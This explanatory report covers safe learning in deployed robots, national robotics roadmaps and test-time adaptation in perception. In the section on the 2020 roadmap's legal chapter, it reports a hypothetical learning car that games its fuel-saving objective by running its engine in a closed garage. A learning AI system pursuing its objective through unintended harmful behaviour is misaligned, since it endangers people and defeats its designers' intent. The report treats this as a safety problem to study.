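# Safe learning and adaptation in deployed robots: requirements and practice

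## What does it mean for a deployed robot to learn, and why is it a safety problem?

A robot senses its surroundings, works out what to do and moves, repeating this cycle many times a second. Cameras, joint sensors and force sensors supply measurements, software uses them to estimate where things are, a planner or controller picks an action, and motors carry it out. The rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does is called its policy, and in recent robots it is often a neural network.

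Deployment-time learning is any change to a robot's models, policy or stored data that comes from its experience after it enters service. It can affect the software that recognises objects, the model that predicts how the robot will move, or the policy itself. A vacuum cleaner learns in this sense when it redraws its map after the sofa moves, and so does a warehouse arm when its makers retrain its grasping network on data from last month's dropped parcels.

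Software engineers often draw such learning as a second, slower loop around the first. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) adopts a version in which the software monitors the robot, analyses what has changed, plans an adaptation and executes it, adding to a store of knowledge with each round. A recent extension adds a phase called Legitimate, in which the software verifies that the planned change is safe before it takes effect. How much checking real systems do in this phase depends on the kind of change.

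### Five kinds of change

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts adaptation by whether it is stored in temporary context, in a retained record outside the neural network, or in the network's parameters. Where a change is stored determines how long it lasts and how to reset it. A slightly finer division is useful for safety, because how quickly a change happens and what checks apply to it also matter.

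The mildest case is a frozen policy that infers current conditions from recent history. Its parameters do not change while the robot operates. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built such a controller for a four-legged walking robot in *RMA*. They trained the policy in simulation, where friction, payload and motor strength were known, and gave it an eight-number summary of such factors. These factors are unknown on the real robot, so a second network estimates the summary from the last half-second of states and commands. This works because a joint that moves less than commanded is evidence about the load or the ground. The estimate updates ten times a second, and the policy acts a hundred times a second. Nobody checks individual estimates, but the designers test the whole mechanism beforehand over stated ranges, such as payloads of 0 to 6 kg in training and up to 7 kg in testing. Outdoors,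 the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure, but it succeeded in only 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail.

Inference from history is limited because the history may not contain the necessary information. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) reports that the estimate can be noisy for this reason, and describes training the policy further with imperfect estimates to compensate. The same approach is now used in vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn images and verbal instructions into robot actions. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes one that conditions each action on a window of what the robot has just seen and done. It also describes a failure in which the network merely copies its recent actions and breaks down when the recent past is ambiguous or atypical.

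Online estimation of a few parameters goes further, because the robot refits a small model of itself. In *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the large policy stays frozen and the software corrects its commands before they reach the motors. After each short burst of actions, the software uses a model of the original robot to compute which commands would have produced the observed motion. If those commands are half the size of the ones the policy sent, the robot has probably lost half its response, and the software scales up the next commands. For each axis of motion, it weighs three hypotheses: that nothing has changed, that the response has a new gain and offset, or that the response depends on the robot's state, as when a heavy object appears in the gripper. The software gives a hypothesis more weight only for predicting data not yet used to fit it. This is a limited check, since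 it runs inside the control loop and no person sees the result before the robot acts on it. In simulation, the fitted gain reached the true one within four to six bursts.

Maps and memories accumulate more slowly, and they last. A robot may store the locations of rooms it has visited, or a correction that a worker once gave it, and retrieve the entry months later without any change to its network parameters. Each entry can alter behaviour as soon as the robot retrieves it, and the designer decides whether to screen entries when they are stored or retrieved. Entries can also become outdated. Huang and colleagues note that a retained correction helps only while its conditions remain valid. For example, a memory that an aisle is clear is worse than no memory once somebody has put a shelf there.

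A robot can also train its policy on its own hardware. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on methods that combine machine learning with control theory, gives a small example in which software tunes one setting of a controller that balances a pole. Each trial takes 30 seconds, and the software finds a near-optimal setting after five iterations. Training a whole neural network by trial and error takes far more data, and performance can get worse during training because the method tries random actions to discover better ones. The tutorial lists no intrinsic guarantee for the most common family of such methods, so a check exists only if the engineers add one.

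Finally, fleet updates send many robots a new software version that was trained away from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes. A central computer trained one shared policy on successes, failures and human interventions, and sent the updated policy to the robots every 50 training steps. The published algorithm doesn't test an update before redeploying it, although an operator could take over a robot that went wrong. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots, which could run different versions of the policy at the same time. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The researchers ran 120 trials per task for each policy they evaluated, on two robots that had supplied no training data, and the final policies succeeded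 in 93.3% to 99.2% of them. This was a real test, but the robots collecting the training data had already been running intermediate versions.

### The formal setting

Control theory gives the problem a precise form. Schoellig and colleagues describe a robot and its surroundings as a system that moves in time steps, numbered k:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),  u(k) = π(x(k)),  g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0.

For a delivery trolley, the state x might be its position and speed. The command to the motors is u, and w stands for disturbances such as a wet floor. The function f describes how the state evolves, and π is the policy. The last expression is a safety constraint, a condition on states and actions that must hold. If the trolley must stay at least half a metre from people, g is 0.5 minus the distance in metres, which is positive exactly when the trolley is too close. Engineers rarely know f in full,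 so they combine a physics model with a part learned from data, and often treat the remaining model error as part of w. Deployment-time learning means changing the policy, the information it works from, or the model of f behind it while the robot is in service.

Task performance, stability and safety are separate properties of this system. Performance is a measure that the designer wants to improve, such as tracking error, energy use or the share of parcels delivered. Stability concerns where the system tends to go. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if a robot that starts close to it stays close and converges to it. Safety requires the constraint to hold at every step. An arm can converge on its target and still hit a worker on the way. Caution alone is not enough either. In work by Kumar and colleagues, a robot trained naively with penalties for effort and jerky motion learned to stay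 where it was. A 95% success rate does not show whether the other 5% of attempts misplaced a carton or crushed someone's hand.

A robot can satisfy its constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. Suppose the trolley is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. When it is 1.5 metres from the wall, it hasn't touched anything, but no command can prevent the collision. Engineers therefore look for a safe set, a set of states from which some available action always keeps the robot within its constraints.

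A guarantee that the robot will stay there comes in different strengths. A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance within a stated bound, and covers nothing outside it. A probabilistic guarantee assumes a distribution of disturbances and promises that the constraint will hold with, say, 99.9% probability. If that figure applies to one shift, a fleet of 100 robots that each work one shift a day may still produce a violation about every ten days. Weaker again is a budget on expected cost, common in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which limits violations on average:

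E[Σ c(x(k), u(k))] ≤ d.

Here c measures the violation at each step and d is the amount the designer will tolerate, so a robot can stay within the limit and still hit someone. All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about f and w. Learning can strengthen the guarantees by reducing the model's error, or void them by making the error larger than the bound assumed in the proof.

### Why learning makes safety harder

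Most machine learning was developed on fixed data. A program that labels photographs does not change the next photograph. A robot's predictions, as Christensen, Amato and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, become physical actions that alter its surroundings and the consequences of its next action. In the notation above, the states x that the robot visits depend on π, so a new policy produces new data. This causes one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a learned component was trained on and those it meets. Kumar and colleagues faced this problem during training. If they had trained their estimator only on smooth walks, it would have seen no examples of stumbling and been least reliable just when the robot began to stumble. They instead trained it on the states that its own poor early estimates produced.

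A robot's surroundings and body can also change independently of its policy, and cameras may not detect the change. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changes to physical conditions, together with table geometry and camera position, cut one policy's success rate from 91.8% to 44.2%. Changes to appearance and layout alone reduced it by at most 6 percentage points. A robot that performs well in varied lighting and clutter may therefore still fail when its load or joints change.

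Learning by trial and error assumes the robot can try again, but some errors, such as breaking an object or injuring a person, cannot be undone. This problem is easy to miss in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On hardware, Kumar and colleagues judged that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data might be practically infeasible, since a robot without a good policy would fall often and damage itself. *LocoFormer* (2025), which describes one walking model for many robot bodies, reports that in highly unstable cases the robot fails its first trial and adapts over later ones. This is a good result in a laboratory with mats on the floor, but if the robot is beside a person, the first failure could injure them.

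The remaining difficulty is that test results apply only to the combination of policy, robot and surroundings that was tested, and changing π makes the closed loop a different system. The new version may well be better on average, but it may also have lost a behaviour that the old one had, in a situation missing from the new training data. If the policy changes every 50 training steps, there is little time to detect such a loss, and full retesting after every change is expensive. Sartaj and colleagues list assurance after each adaptation among the field's unsolved problems.

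### The risk of not adapting

A robot can become unsafe even if its software never changes. If the trolley's brakes wear until they deliver half their original force, its stopping distance at 2 metres per second grows from 2 metres to 4. The software still contains the old safe set, which now includes states from which the trolley cannot stop in time, so the original safety guarantee no longer holds.

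Such hidden changes can have large effects. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues subjected five frozen policies to eleven physical shifts, including weakened joints and unseen loads. Average success was 27.8% without adaptation and 62.9% with it. In one case, a hidden load of 35 newtons acted on the arm as it carried a box of cream cheese. The frozen policy planned the right motion and sent its usual commands, but the arm dropped the box short of the basket. The success rates don't measure harm, but the fault is of the same type as the trolley's, because a command no longer produces the motion the software expects.

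A designer could instead train one fixed policy to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Kumar and colleagues object that this sacrifices performance for robustness and yields an overly conservative policy. It also offers no assurance outside the range the designer anticipated. However, adaptation can also reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others, requiring that adaptation lower the success rate of an unchanged robot by no more than five percentage points. None of the seven met that standard. Zhang and colleagues invented the winning method, so their comparison calls for some caution, but the danger is plausible because software that keeps making corrections will sometimes respond to noise.

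Slow wear often has a simpler remedy. A runtime monitor, a component that checks a running robot for signs that its assumptions have failed, could compare the trolley's braking with the model and halt the trolley until a technician replaces the pads. This works wherever stopping is harmless, but a legged robot whose knee locks in mid-stride can't stop safely. In *LocoFormer*, a robot in that condition tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto its other three legs and was walking again after two to three seconds, which is too little time for anyone to approve the change.

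## What do national robotics roadmaps ask of robots that learn?

When a robot has to adapt faster than anyone can approve the change, assurance that it will adapt safely has to come from earlier research. *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, revised every few years, sets out which robotics research US researchers and robotics companies think the country should fund. Its requests about safe learning have become more specific over time, but few have a target date, and fewer have a numerical target for judging whether they have been met.

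### Who writes the US roadmap

The first edition grew out of a robotics conference in Atlanta, and its organisers presented it to members of Congress in May 2009. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps set directions for computing research, supported the work. It lists updates in 2013, 2016 and 2020, and a mid-cycle update in 2023. The latest full edition appeared in April 2024. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist now at UC San Diego, has led the effort throughout.

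Contributors come mainly from universities and companies. The Computing Research Association's press release for the first edition, *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009), reports 140 contributors, and the 2020 edition reports 120. For the 2024 edition, Christensen and colleagues drew on about 120 short papers, held three workshops and then wrote the text with a smaller group in San Diego. Employees of Boston Dynamics, FANUC, Yaskawa and Google DeepMind took part, so some contributors who describe what learning robots should do also build them.

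The U.S. robotics roadmap is not binding, so manufacturers can ignore it. In Georgia Institute of Technology's *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), the workshop organisers take sole responsibility for the text and state that it does not represent the National Science Foundation, which funded the group behind it. Christensen and colleagues describe the 2020 edition as mainly a technical document, meant to help the government decide how much support to give and what to prioritise.

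The roadmap influences research through funding. UC San Diego credits the first edition with leading to the National Robotics Initiative, a federal programme that began in 2011 with more than $100 million a year. By 2024 the government had closed the programme, and Christensen and colleagues described the remaining investments as smaller and largely uncoordinated. The 2013 edition presents its goals for service robots as possible "with sustained research and development", so a missed target date may mean that the problem was harder than the contributors thought or that the funding stopped.

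Christensen and colleagues wanted the 2009 study to steer basic research towards problems whose solution would let American companies lead in deploying robots. That aim partly explains why most of the dated goals describe what robots will be able to do, and why safety often appears in a separate chapter or not at all.

### The 2013 edition

Slides from a talk by Christensen, with charts that run to 2009, already list "Learning and Adaptation" among the research areas for healthcare robots, alongside formal methods and control. In the 2013 edition of the roadmap, the chapters on manufacturing, healthcare and service robots each have a section with that title, but the sections differ in how much they call for.

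In manufacturing, the purpose of learning is to cut costs. A factory robot usually needs jigs, conveyors, extra sensors and software to keep every part in a known place, and these typically cost several times as much as the robot. A robot that tolerated more uncertainty could do without much of this equipment. The workshop organisers suggest that a person perform the task several times while the robot watches. The robot would then practise by "repeatedly performing the same task safely", comparing its results with the person's. They do not explain how to keep the practice safe while the robot is still making mistakes.

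They also suggest iterative learning, in which the robot uses the errors from one run to correct its commands in the next, until it is faster and more reliable than the person who taught it. Extra speed is useful in a factory, but the kinetic energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm that learns to move 20% faster carries 44% more energy into a collision. A safety assessment made at the original speed would no longer cover it.

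The healthcare chapter contains the strongest request about learning in any edition. Learning algorithms for medical and assistive robots must provide "guaranteed levels of system performance", including safety and stability, "while learning new policies, behaviors, and skills". For example, a rehabilitation robot that learns how hard to push a stroke patient's arm must keep the force within safe limits in every session, including the first. The chapter does not specify whether the guarantee should be worst-case, probabilistic or only a limit on average violations.

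The same chapter says that researchers gathering clinical evidence need new methods for "measuring and evaluating adaptive technologies that change along with the interaction with the user". A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but if a hundred patients each take home a robot that adapts to them, after a year the robots may have a hundred different policies, none of them the one the trial began with. The organisers call for funding for trials of a year or longer, but researchers would need a way to specify which robot those trials had tested. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification, might help, though the chapter notes that most such work does not yet account for uncertainty to the extent that medical robots require.

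### Skills and safety on separate schedules

The 2013 edition sets goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead in each area it covers. The chapter on service robots, such as those for warehouses, hospitals and homes, includes goals for learning. By 2018, robots were to learn basic skills from observation, demonstration and trial and error, and to make minor adaptations by themselves when conditions differed slightly. By 2023, they were to combine skills and recognise the kinds of situation in which a skill would work. By 2028, they are to acquire new skills continuously and improve the ones they have.

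A second schedule, for safety, set a target of worldwide agreement by 2018 on safety standards for every category of service robot, including limits on impacts and on the energy a robot may transfer to a person. Professional robots with arms were to work safely beside trained people by 2018 and beside untrained people by 2023. By 2028, the goal extends to untrained people in all public, personal and professional settings.

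The two schedules have little to do with each other. The goals for skills set no conditions on what the robot may do while it learns, and those for safety do not mention that its behaviour may change. The safety goals also rely on what the chapter calls inherently safe hardware and software. Light arms and soft surfaces limit the harm from a collision however the policy changes, but they offer less protection when a robot learns to put a hot pan within a child's reach.

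One proposal in the chapter connects learning with a safeguard. Within five to ten years, a robot was to detect while running whether the statistical model behind its plans still described its surroundings. If the model had become invalid, the robot would update it and decide when and what to re-plan. The proposal combines a runtime monitor with automatic repair, and its goal was months of uninterrupted, loosely supervised operation. Detection is easier to defend than repair, because a delivery trolley that detects it is braking badly can stop, whereas one that revises its braking model from a few noisy stops may make the model worse.

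The chapter gives its clearest numbers for human supervision. In 2013 the largest fleets had between 1,000 and 10,000 robots and carried out 10,000 to 100,000 tasks an hour, with one supervisor for about ten robots. The organisers wanted one supervisor for 100 robots within five years and for 1,000 within ten. At the upper end of these figures, a fleet of 10,000 robots would go from 1,000 supervisors to ten, each responsible for 10,000 tasks an hour, or almost three every second. A person cannot check individual actions at that rate, so software would have to catch any bad habits the robots learned.

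Robots that learn from each other raise a related problem. The manufacturing chapter proposes cloud robotics, in which robots share outcomes, trajectories and control policies through remote computers. It lists security, privacy and communication delays as challenges, but not the risk that a policy that is safe on one robot may be unsafe on another. Even two robots of the same model can differ in wear and load. A braking policy learned on a trolley with new brakes could cause a collision on a trolley with old ones.

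### How the 2013 edition measures factory safety

In the manufacturing chapter, the organisers argue that robots need not be completely harmless but should not add to the danger already present in factories. They compare robots to cars, which society accepted despite the danger by learning their limits and risks. They propose counting lost work days, and would consider robots safe enough if automation does not increase the number.

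This criterion usefully counts injuries to people instead of features of the machine, and it applies equally to a frozen policy and one that changes every night. However, a small factory that loses a few days a year to injuries would need several years of records to notice that the risk had doubled, and a learning robot might replace its policy many times in that period. The figure would also mix the robot's effect with those of new staff, busier shifts and changes to other machines, and it would show a problem only after somebody had been hurt.

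The 2016 edition of the roadmap added material on public safety, earth science and workforce development (Matarić, *2016 Robotics Roadmap and the National Robotics Initiative 2.0*, 2017). It also called for better policy frameworks so that self-driving cars and commercial drones could enter everyday life safely, according to Robohub's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016).

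### The 2020 edition

By 2020 machine learning had transformed image recognition, and Christensen and colleagues expected it to do more for robots than reduce engineering costs. They write that future robots will face thousands of tasks that rarely repeat, in changing surroundings, and that nobody can program all of these in advance. The robots will also need to compensate for their own wear. Learning is therefore partly a means of staying safe, as the example of worn brakes shows.

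The edition also warns against enthusiasm that outpaces research. A robot cannot undo some of its mistakes, and Christensen and colleagues call learning "rapidly and safely" under such conditions a critical research area "still in its nascent stages". Speed and safety conflict because a robot learns fastest by trying actions whose outcome it can't predict, and those are the actions most likely to break something.

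Reinforcement learning needs so many trials that engineers have to run most of them in a simulator, but the edition describes the gap between simulators and real robots as vast, so some learning must continue on hardware. It therefore calls for methods that need far fewer trials. Such methods would give robots fewer chances to cause harm, but they would not limit how much harm a single trial could do.

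Christensen and colleagues also want future robots to use data to build models of how they and their surroundings will behave. Experts have traditionally written these models by hand, but learning them would be particularly useful for soft materials, whose motion is hard to describe with equations. Christensen and colleagues regard such models as critical to safety guarantees, and a guarantee that relies on a learned model could fail where the data are sparse.

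According to the edition, the mathematics lagged far behind. Reachable-set analysis, one way to guarantee safety, computes every state that a robot could reach from its current one. In 2020 it worked only for certain kinds of equation, and even six dimensions were "a stretch". A trolley on a flat floor needs about four dimensions: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. A humanoid with 40 joints needs at least 80, because each joint has both a position and a speed. Christensen and colleagues hoped that newer techniques would close the gap.

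Their goals for learning are brief, and none of them covers safety, although the same section calls safe learning a critical problem. Within five years, engineers were to apply robot learning to existing, conventional robots, which would continuously improve at defined tasks in "fairly constrained environments". Within ten years, learning was to work on more varied and complex robots, and researchers were to have large, realistic datasets and benchmarks. The 15-year vision is for robots to operate seamlessly alongside people. The example is Level 5 driving, in which a car drives itself anywhere a person could, and the edition predicts that it will be on sale to a wide part of the population by then.

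The edition covers safety in its chapter on law, ethics and economics, which leaves government to decide how safe is safe enough. The chapter recommends that the Federal Aviation Administration set thresholds for delivery drones and that the federal road safety agency do the same for autonomous vehicles. Engineers would then need techniques to test whether a robot meets those thresholds. Professions that certify their own members would also have to decide how their standards apply to machines. Doctors, for instance, would have to approve a robot before it performed surgery autonomously. Christensen and colleagues add that outside researchers should be free to examine robots for safety, and that US laws on computer access and copyright may deter them.

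The chapter does not propose a threshold, but elsewhere the edition uses human drivers as a benchmark for cars, at about 100 million miles between fatal accidents. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 miles a day would take 333 days to cover that distance. If the cars received new driving software every month, those miles would be split among about 11 versions, and none would have enough to support a comparison with human drivers.

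### A car that experiments

The legal chapter also contains the roadmap's best example of harm from learning during deployment. Christensen and colleagues imagine a car that experiments with ways to save fuel. The car might discover that it can run its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery, which nobody intended or foresaw and which could cause serious harm.

The car in this example learns successfully. It finds a behaviour that scores well on the measure its designers chose, and it may satisfy every safety constraint they wrote down. In the notation used earlier, the function g covers distances and speeds but has no term for exhaust in an enclosed space. Better algorithms for satisfying the constraints would not prevent the accident. The designers would need either more constraints or a limit on how far the car may depart from behaviour that somebody has examined.

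Christensen and colleagues use the case to raise a question of liability. American courts generally compensate injuries that somebody intended or could have foreseen, but an experimenting machine may cause an injury that nobody intended or could have foreseen. They also describe a simpler case, in which a home robot injures someone while running software that its owner bought from another company. In both cases, the maker sold the robot before it acquired the harmful behaviour. Later rules on products that change after sale must address the same problem.

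### The 2024 edition

In the 2024 edition, Christensen and colleagues treat learning after sale as a requirement, at least for home robots, because homes, families and preferences vary so much. The learning must be quick at first, so that the robot is useful out of the box, and then "continue indefinitely" as people's needs change. Setup should involve few questions, and users should be able to correct the robot at any time. A robot in a shared home must also recognise each person and adapt to them. This creates a safety problem that the passage does not discuss, because a robot that mistakes a frail grandparent for a teenager may apply the teenager's preference for speed to the grandparent.

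A separate passage, on running AI on the robot's own computers, makes continual learning a research goal. The goal is for robots to acquire skills incrementally and improve with experience, through methods such as reinforcement learning during operation. The passage calls for long-term autonomy and versatility, and does not mention checks on what the robot learns.

Those checks appear under other headings. In the section on control, Christensen and colleagues call safety the fundamental requirement and see "a growing need to certify safety" of controllers that engineers build from data. They note that safety software often needs a lot of computation but must run in real time on a small computer inside the robot. The section on security and safety adds that standards must account for machine learning, so that learning systems meet certifications that used to apply to more predictable machines.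 The edition names established standards for factory robots but reports "a significant need for up-to-date standards" for more general uses. It also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that take over when something goes wrong.

The discussion of perception shows most clearly how demanding certification should be. A car that fails to detect a person in front of it 1% of the time is unacceptable, and so is a home robot that grasps objects wrongly 5% of the time. These figures rule out many vision systems that do very well on standard tests, where an error rate below 5% is considered remarkable. However, the edition does not give an acceptable rate, which must depend on the consequences of an error, since a robot that grasps wrongly 5% of the time may be tolerable when it handles socks but not when it handles kitchen knives.

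### Testing the whole robot

Christensen and colleagues' most useful request in 2024 is that engineers judge a learned component by how it affects the entire robot. Suppose a trolley gets a new vision network that detects more people but takes half a second longer to do it. The new network does better on a test of images, but a trolley moving at 2 metres per second now travels an extra metre before it begins to brake.

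The roadmaps acknowledge that testing complete robots is slow, citing self-driving car companies that cover millions of miles in tests. They suggest three lines of research to speed it up. The first is active testing, which would search for the scenarios that reveal most about a robot. The second would use records from earlier runs to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The third would try to extend formal verification to complete robots in places that are hard to model.

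Scenario tests, old records and formal proofs each have a limit when the robot keeps learning. Scenarios that exposed the weaknesses of last month's policy may miss those of this month's. Old records contain little about actions that the old policy never took, so records from a trolley that always braked early don't show what happens when it brakes late. A formal proof covers the policy and model it was based on, and a change to either requires a new proof.

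The edition calls for home robots to learn indefinitely and for engineers to certify learned controllers and test whole systems. These goals conflict because a robot that adjusted itself daily would never finish being tested if every change required a full evaluation. One way to reconcile them is to certify the limits within which a robot may change, instead of certifying each version. Another is to collect what robots learn and release it in occasional updates that engineers can test. The edition doesn't recommend one over the other.

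### Goals, dates and criteria

The table lists the main requests related to learning. Where an edition gives a number of years, the date is counted from its publication.

| Source | What it asks for | By when | Measurable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Institute of Technology, 2013, manufacturing | Robots that learn from demonstration and practise safely | No date | None for learning; for factory robots in general, no increase in lost work days |
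| The same, healthcare | Guaranteed safety and stability during learning | No date | None |
| The same, service robots | Detecting when a robot's model no longer fits its surroundings | 2018 to 2023 | Partial: months of loosely supervised operation |
| The same, service robots | Learning basic skills, then combining them, then learning continuously | 2018, 2023, 2028 | None |
| The same, service robots | Worldwide safety standards for all service robots | 2018 | Yes: accepted standards with limits on impact and energy |
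| Christensen and colleagues, 2020 | Continuous improvement at defined tasks on conventional robots | 2025 | None |
| The same | Learning on more complex robots; large datasets and benchmarks | 2030 | None |
| The same | Seamless work alongside people | 2035 | Partial: Level 5 cars widely on sale |
| The same | Safety thresholds from government agencies | No date | Left to the agencies |
| Christensen and colleagues, 2024 | Certification of learned controllers | No date | None |
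| The same | Continual learning on the robot | No date | None |
| The same | Evaluation of learned parts within the whole robot | No date | None |
| The same | Safety standards that account for machine learning | No date | None |

Most of the dates in the roadmaps are for what robots should be able to do. The requests for safe learning, from guarantees during learning in the 2013 roadmap to certification in the 2024 one, have no dates or thresholds. Leaving them out may be honest, since researchers can't easily schedule when they will solve a problem they don't yet know how to solve. But it also leaves a funding agency with no deadline for judging whether the work is behind.

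### Which goals have been met?

The 2020 edition's five-year vision was for 2025, and researchers have largely achieved it in demonstrations. The two fleet experiments described earlier, one with 16 robots and the other with up to 96, closely match its wording. In both, the shared policies improved at defined tasks with experience from use. In the larger experiment, people reset the scene after each attempt, so the surroundings were fairly constrained. Both papers date from 2026, close to the 2025 target. Whether such learning is routine in commercial robots depends on how companies update them.

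The vision was easy to meet because it set no target for how much a robot should improve or how rarely it should fail. It also omitted the word "safely", although the same section of the roadmap had described safety as the hard part. In the 16-robot experiment, new policies were deployed without testing, and in 2025 researchers still considered assurance after each adaptation an unsolved problem. Rapid learning has therefore advanced faster than safe learning.

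The 2013 edition's goal of detecting an invalid model by 2023 has also been partly met. Software that compares a robot's commands with its actual motion can now detect a weakened joint or a hidden load within a few bursts of movement. However, the evidence comes from simulation and short tasks, not from months of loosely supervised work.

The goal with the clearest criterion in the 2013 edition was for every category of service robot to have accepted safety standards by 2018. That goal was not met, and the 2024 edition still reported a significant need for such standards outside industrial robotics. The goal was written with limits on impact and energy in mind, but by 2024 the standards also had to cover robots whose behaviour could change after certification.

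## How does learning enter perception, and how can its errors be bounded?

Perception is often the first part of a robot's behaviour to change, because the robot encounters new lighting, objects and ground as soon as it enters service. Perception software turns measurements from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and other sensors into a description of the scene. On a delivery trolley, this software must locate people, identify surrounding objects, find free space and classify the ground ahead. Neural networks trained on labelled examples can do all four.

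A detector finds people and objects. It typically scores many regions by how likely each is to contain an object, then keeps the highest-scoring region wherever several overlap (Motro and Ghosh, *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, 2019). A segmentation network instead gives every pixel a category, such as person, shelf or floor. Either can miss something that is there, report something that isn't, or put an object in the wrong place.

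These errors are dangerous because the software can check a safety constraint only against its own estimates. If a person is 0.4 metres from the trolley but the detector estimates 0.7 metres, the software computes the function g for the half-metre limit as -0.2, which satisfies the constraint. The true value is 0.1, which violates it. A planner that relies on the same estimate cannot detect the violation.

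### Adapting without labels

Nobody labels the images a working robot collects, so it must adapt without correct answers to learn from. *TestMate* (2026) describes the usual setting, called test-time adaptation. A segmentation network trained on labelled images is used in a new place, and software adjusts it to each image as it arrives, within tight limits on memory and computation.

The common solution is to train the network on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. In many methods, one copy of the network, the teacher, labels the new images, and a second copy, the student, trains on those labels. The teacher's parameters then move a small fraction of the way towards the student's, so a single bad batch has little effect.

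Training a network after every image is slow on a robot's computer. *When to Adapt* (Antonazzi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that avoids training during use. The method keeps a library of small add-ons to the network, each trained beforehand on a different set of labelled images, and blends the ones that best match the current view. The original version chose a new blend for every image, whereas the new one changes the blend only when several signals suggest that the surroundings have changed. This cut adaptations by two orders of magnitude while maintaining accuracy. Engineers can test every add-on before the robot enters service, but not every blend.

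### How a network reinforces its own mistakes

Pseudo-labels contain no outside correction. If the teacher labels a person in a dark coat as floor, the student learns to label dark coats as floor, and the next teacher is more likely to repeat the mistake.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) reproduced this in a model simple enough to analyse. The data came from two equally common groups of numbers, centred on 0 and 2. The classifier started with the correct centres, assigned each new number to a group and shifted that group's centre towards the numbers it had just received. To imitate a difficult stream of data, Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct labels for the upper group. Each flipped number pulled the lower group's centre upwards, so the classifier assigned still more numbers to the lower group. Eventually it assigned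 every number to that group, whose centre had moved to 1. Without the flipped labels, the classifier remained accurate.

The same thing happened with real networks. Hoang and colleagues gave networks that adapt a set of degraded photographs in ten categories, then repeated the whole set 20 times, much as a warehouse robot meets the same lighting every day. A network that never adapted misclassified 43.5% of the images. One established adaptation method cut the error rate to 24.6% on the first pass, but by the seventh it did worse than no adaptation. By the twentieth, its error rate was 70.3% and it labeled almost every animal a deer.

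A short test would have missed this. Another method's error rate rose only from 15.3% to 18.0% over the 20 passes, and the researchers saw the danger of collapse only when they extended the test to 40 passes. On a harder set of images, the same method's error rate rose from 63.6% to 99.9% within 20 passes.

There are partial remedies. Restoring the original network after every 1,000 images kept the error rate near 32% but discarded whatever the network had learned. Hoang and colleagues' own method measures how far the network has moved from its original state and slows the learning as that distance grows. Its error rate stayed between 22% and 25%, though they do not claim that it stops errors from accumulating entirely. For lidar, the method in *No Adaptation Without Observation* (Jiang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) freezes most of the network and blocks updates from unreliable parts of the scene,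 such as distant or partly hidden surfaces that return few measurements.

These experiments used standard image collections, so they don't show how quickly a robot's network would degrade. But the problem has persisted. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) called error accumulation a key bottleneck, and *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) still lists gradual drift, sudden collapse and forgetting earlier abilities as the ways such methods fail.

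### Learning which ground is safe to cross

Terrain is a more favourable case, because a robot physically measures the ground after predicting what it will be like. If its feet slip on what looked like firm gravel, it has evidence that the prediction was wrong.

In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Husky to predict from camera images how easily they could cross terrain. Each robot first spent five minutes on smooth, easy ground. A small network then scored other terrain by how closely the readings from the motors and motion sensors resembled those from the easy ground. The software projected each score onto the camera image of the place where the robot had been, and a second network learned to predict the scores from appearance alone. The dataset held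 about 50,000 images from 11 kinds of terrain.

Learning the terrains one after another made the network forget earlier ones. On the Spot robot, the average overlap between predicted and hand-labelled terrain was 8% when the network trained on new data alone. It rose to 32.5% when the software stored 200 features from earlier terrain and trained the network on them alongside the new data. Training on the stored features at every tenth step instead of every step roughly halved the overlap in the full system.

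The resulting scores describe how much effort the ground takes to cross, not whether it is safe. A smooth loading dock scores well up to its edge, and the robot has no measurements from beyond the edge unless it has fallen off. The scores are also specific to one robot's body. The Husky could drive over low branches that trapped the Spot's legs, and *FLINT* (2026) warns that a robot heavy enough to crush a bush will label it passable, even for a smaller robot that receives the label later.

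*Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that each update must pass before it takes effect. A four-legged Go2 robot predicts from images how far each foot will slip, how hard it will land and three related quantities. While the current predictor stays in use, the software trains a candidate on a mix of new and older footsteps. The candidate replaces the current predictor only if it does better on recent footsteps it has not trained on and its error measure on a reserved set of older footsteps worsens by no more than 0.15%.

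The researchers tested this on a recording of 951 usable footsteps across artificial grass and two kinds of foam, and compared it with a version that checked only recent footsteps. The full check accepted 53 of its 80 candidates, and the weaker one accepted 70 of its 80. Both versions adapted to the new surfaces about equally well, reducing errors by 1.66% on average. On a separate test of the original laboratory floor, errors grew by 0.80% with the full check and 0.92% without it. This benefit is small and comes from a single recording, and the researchers tested navigation only in simulation.

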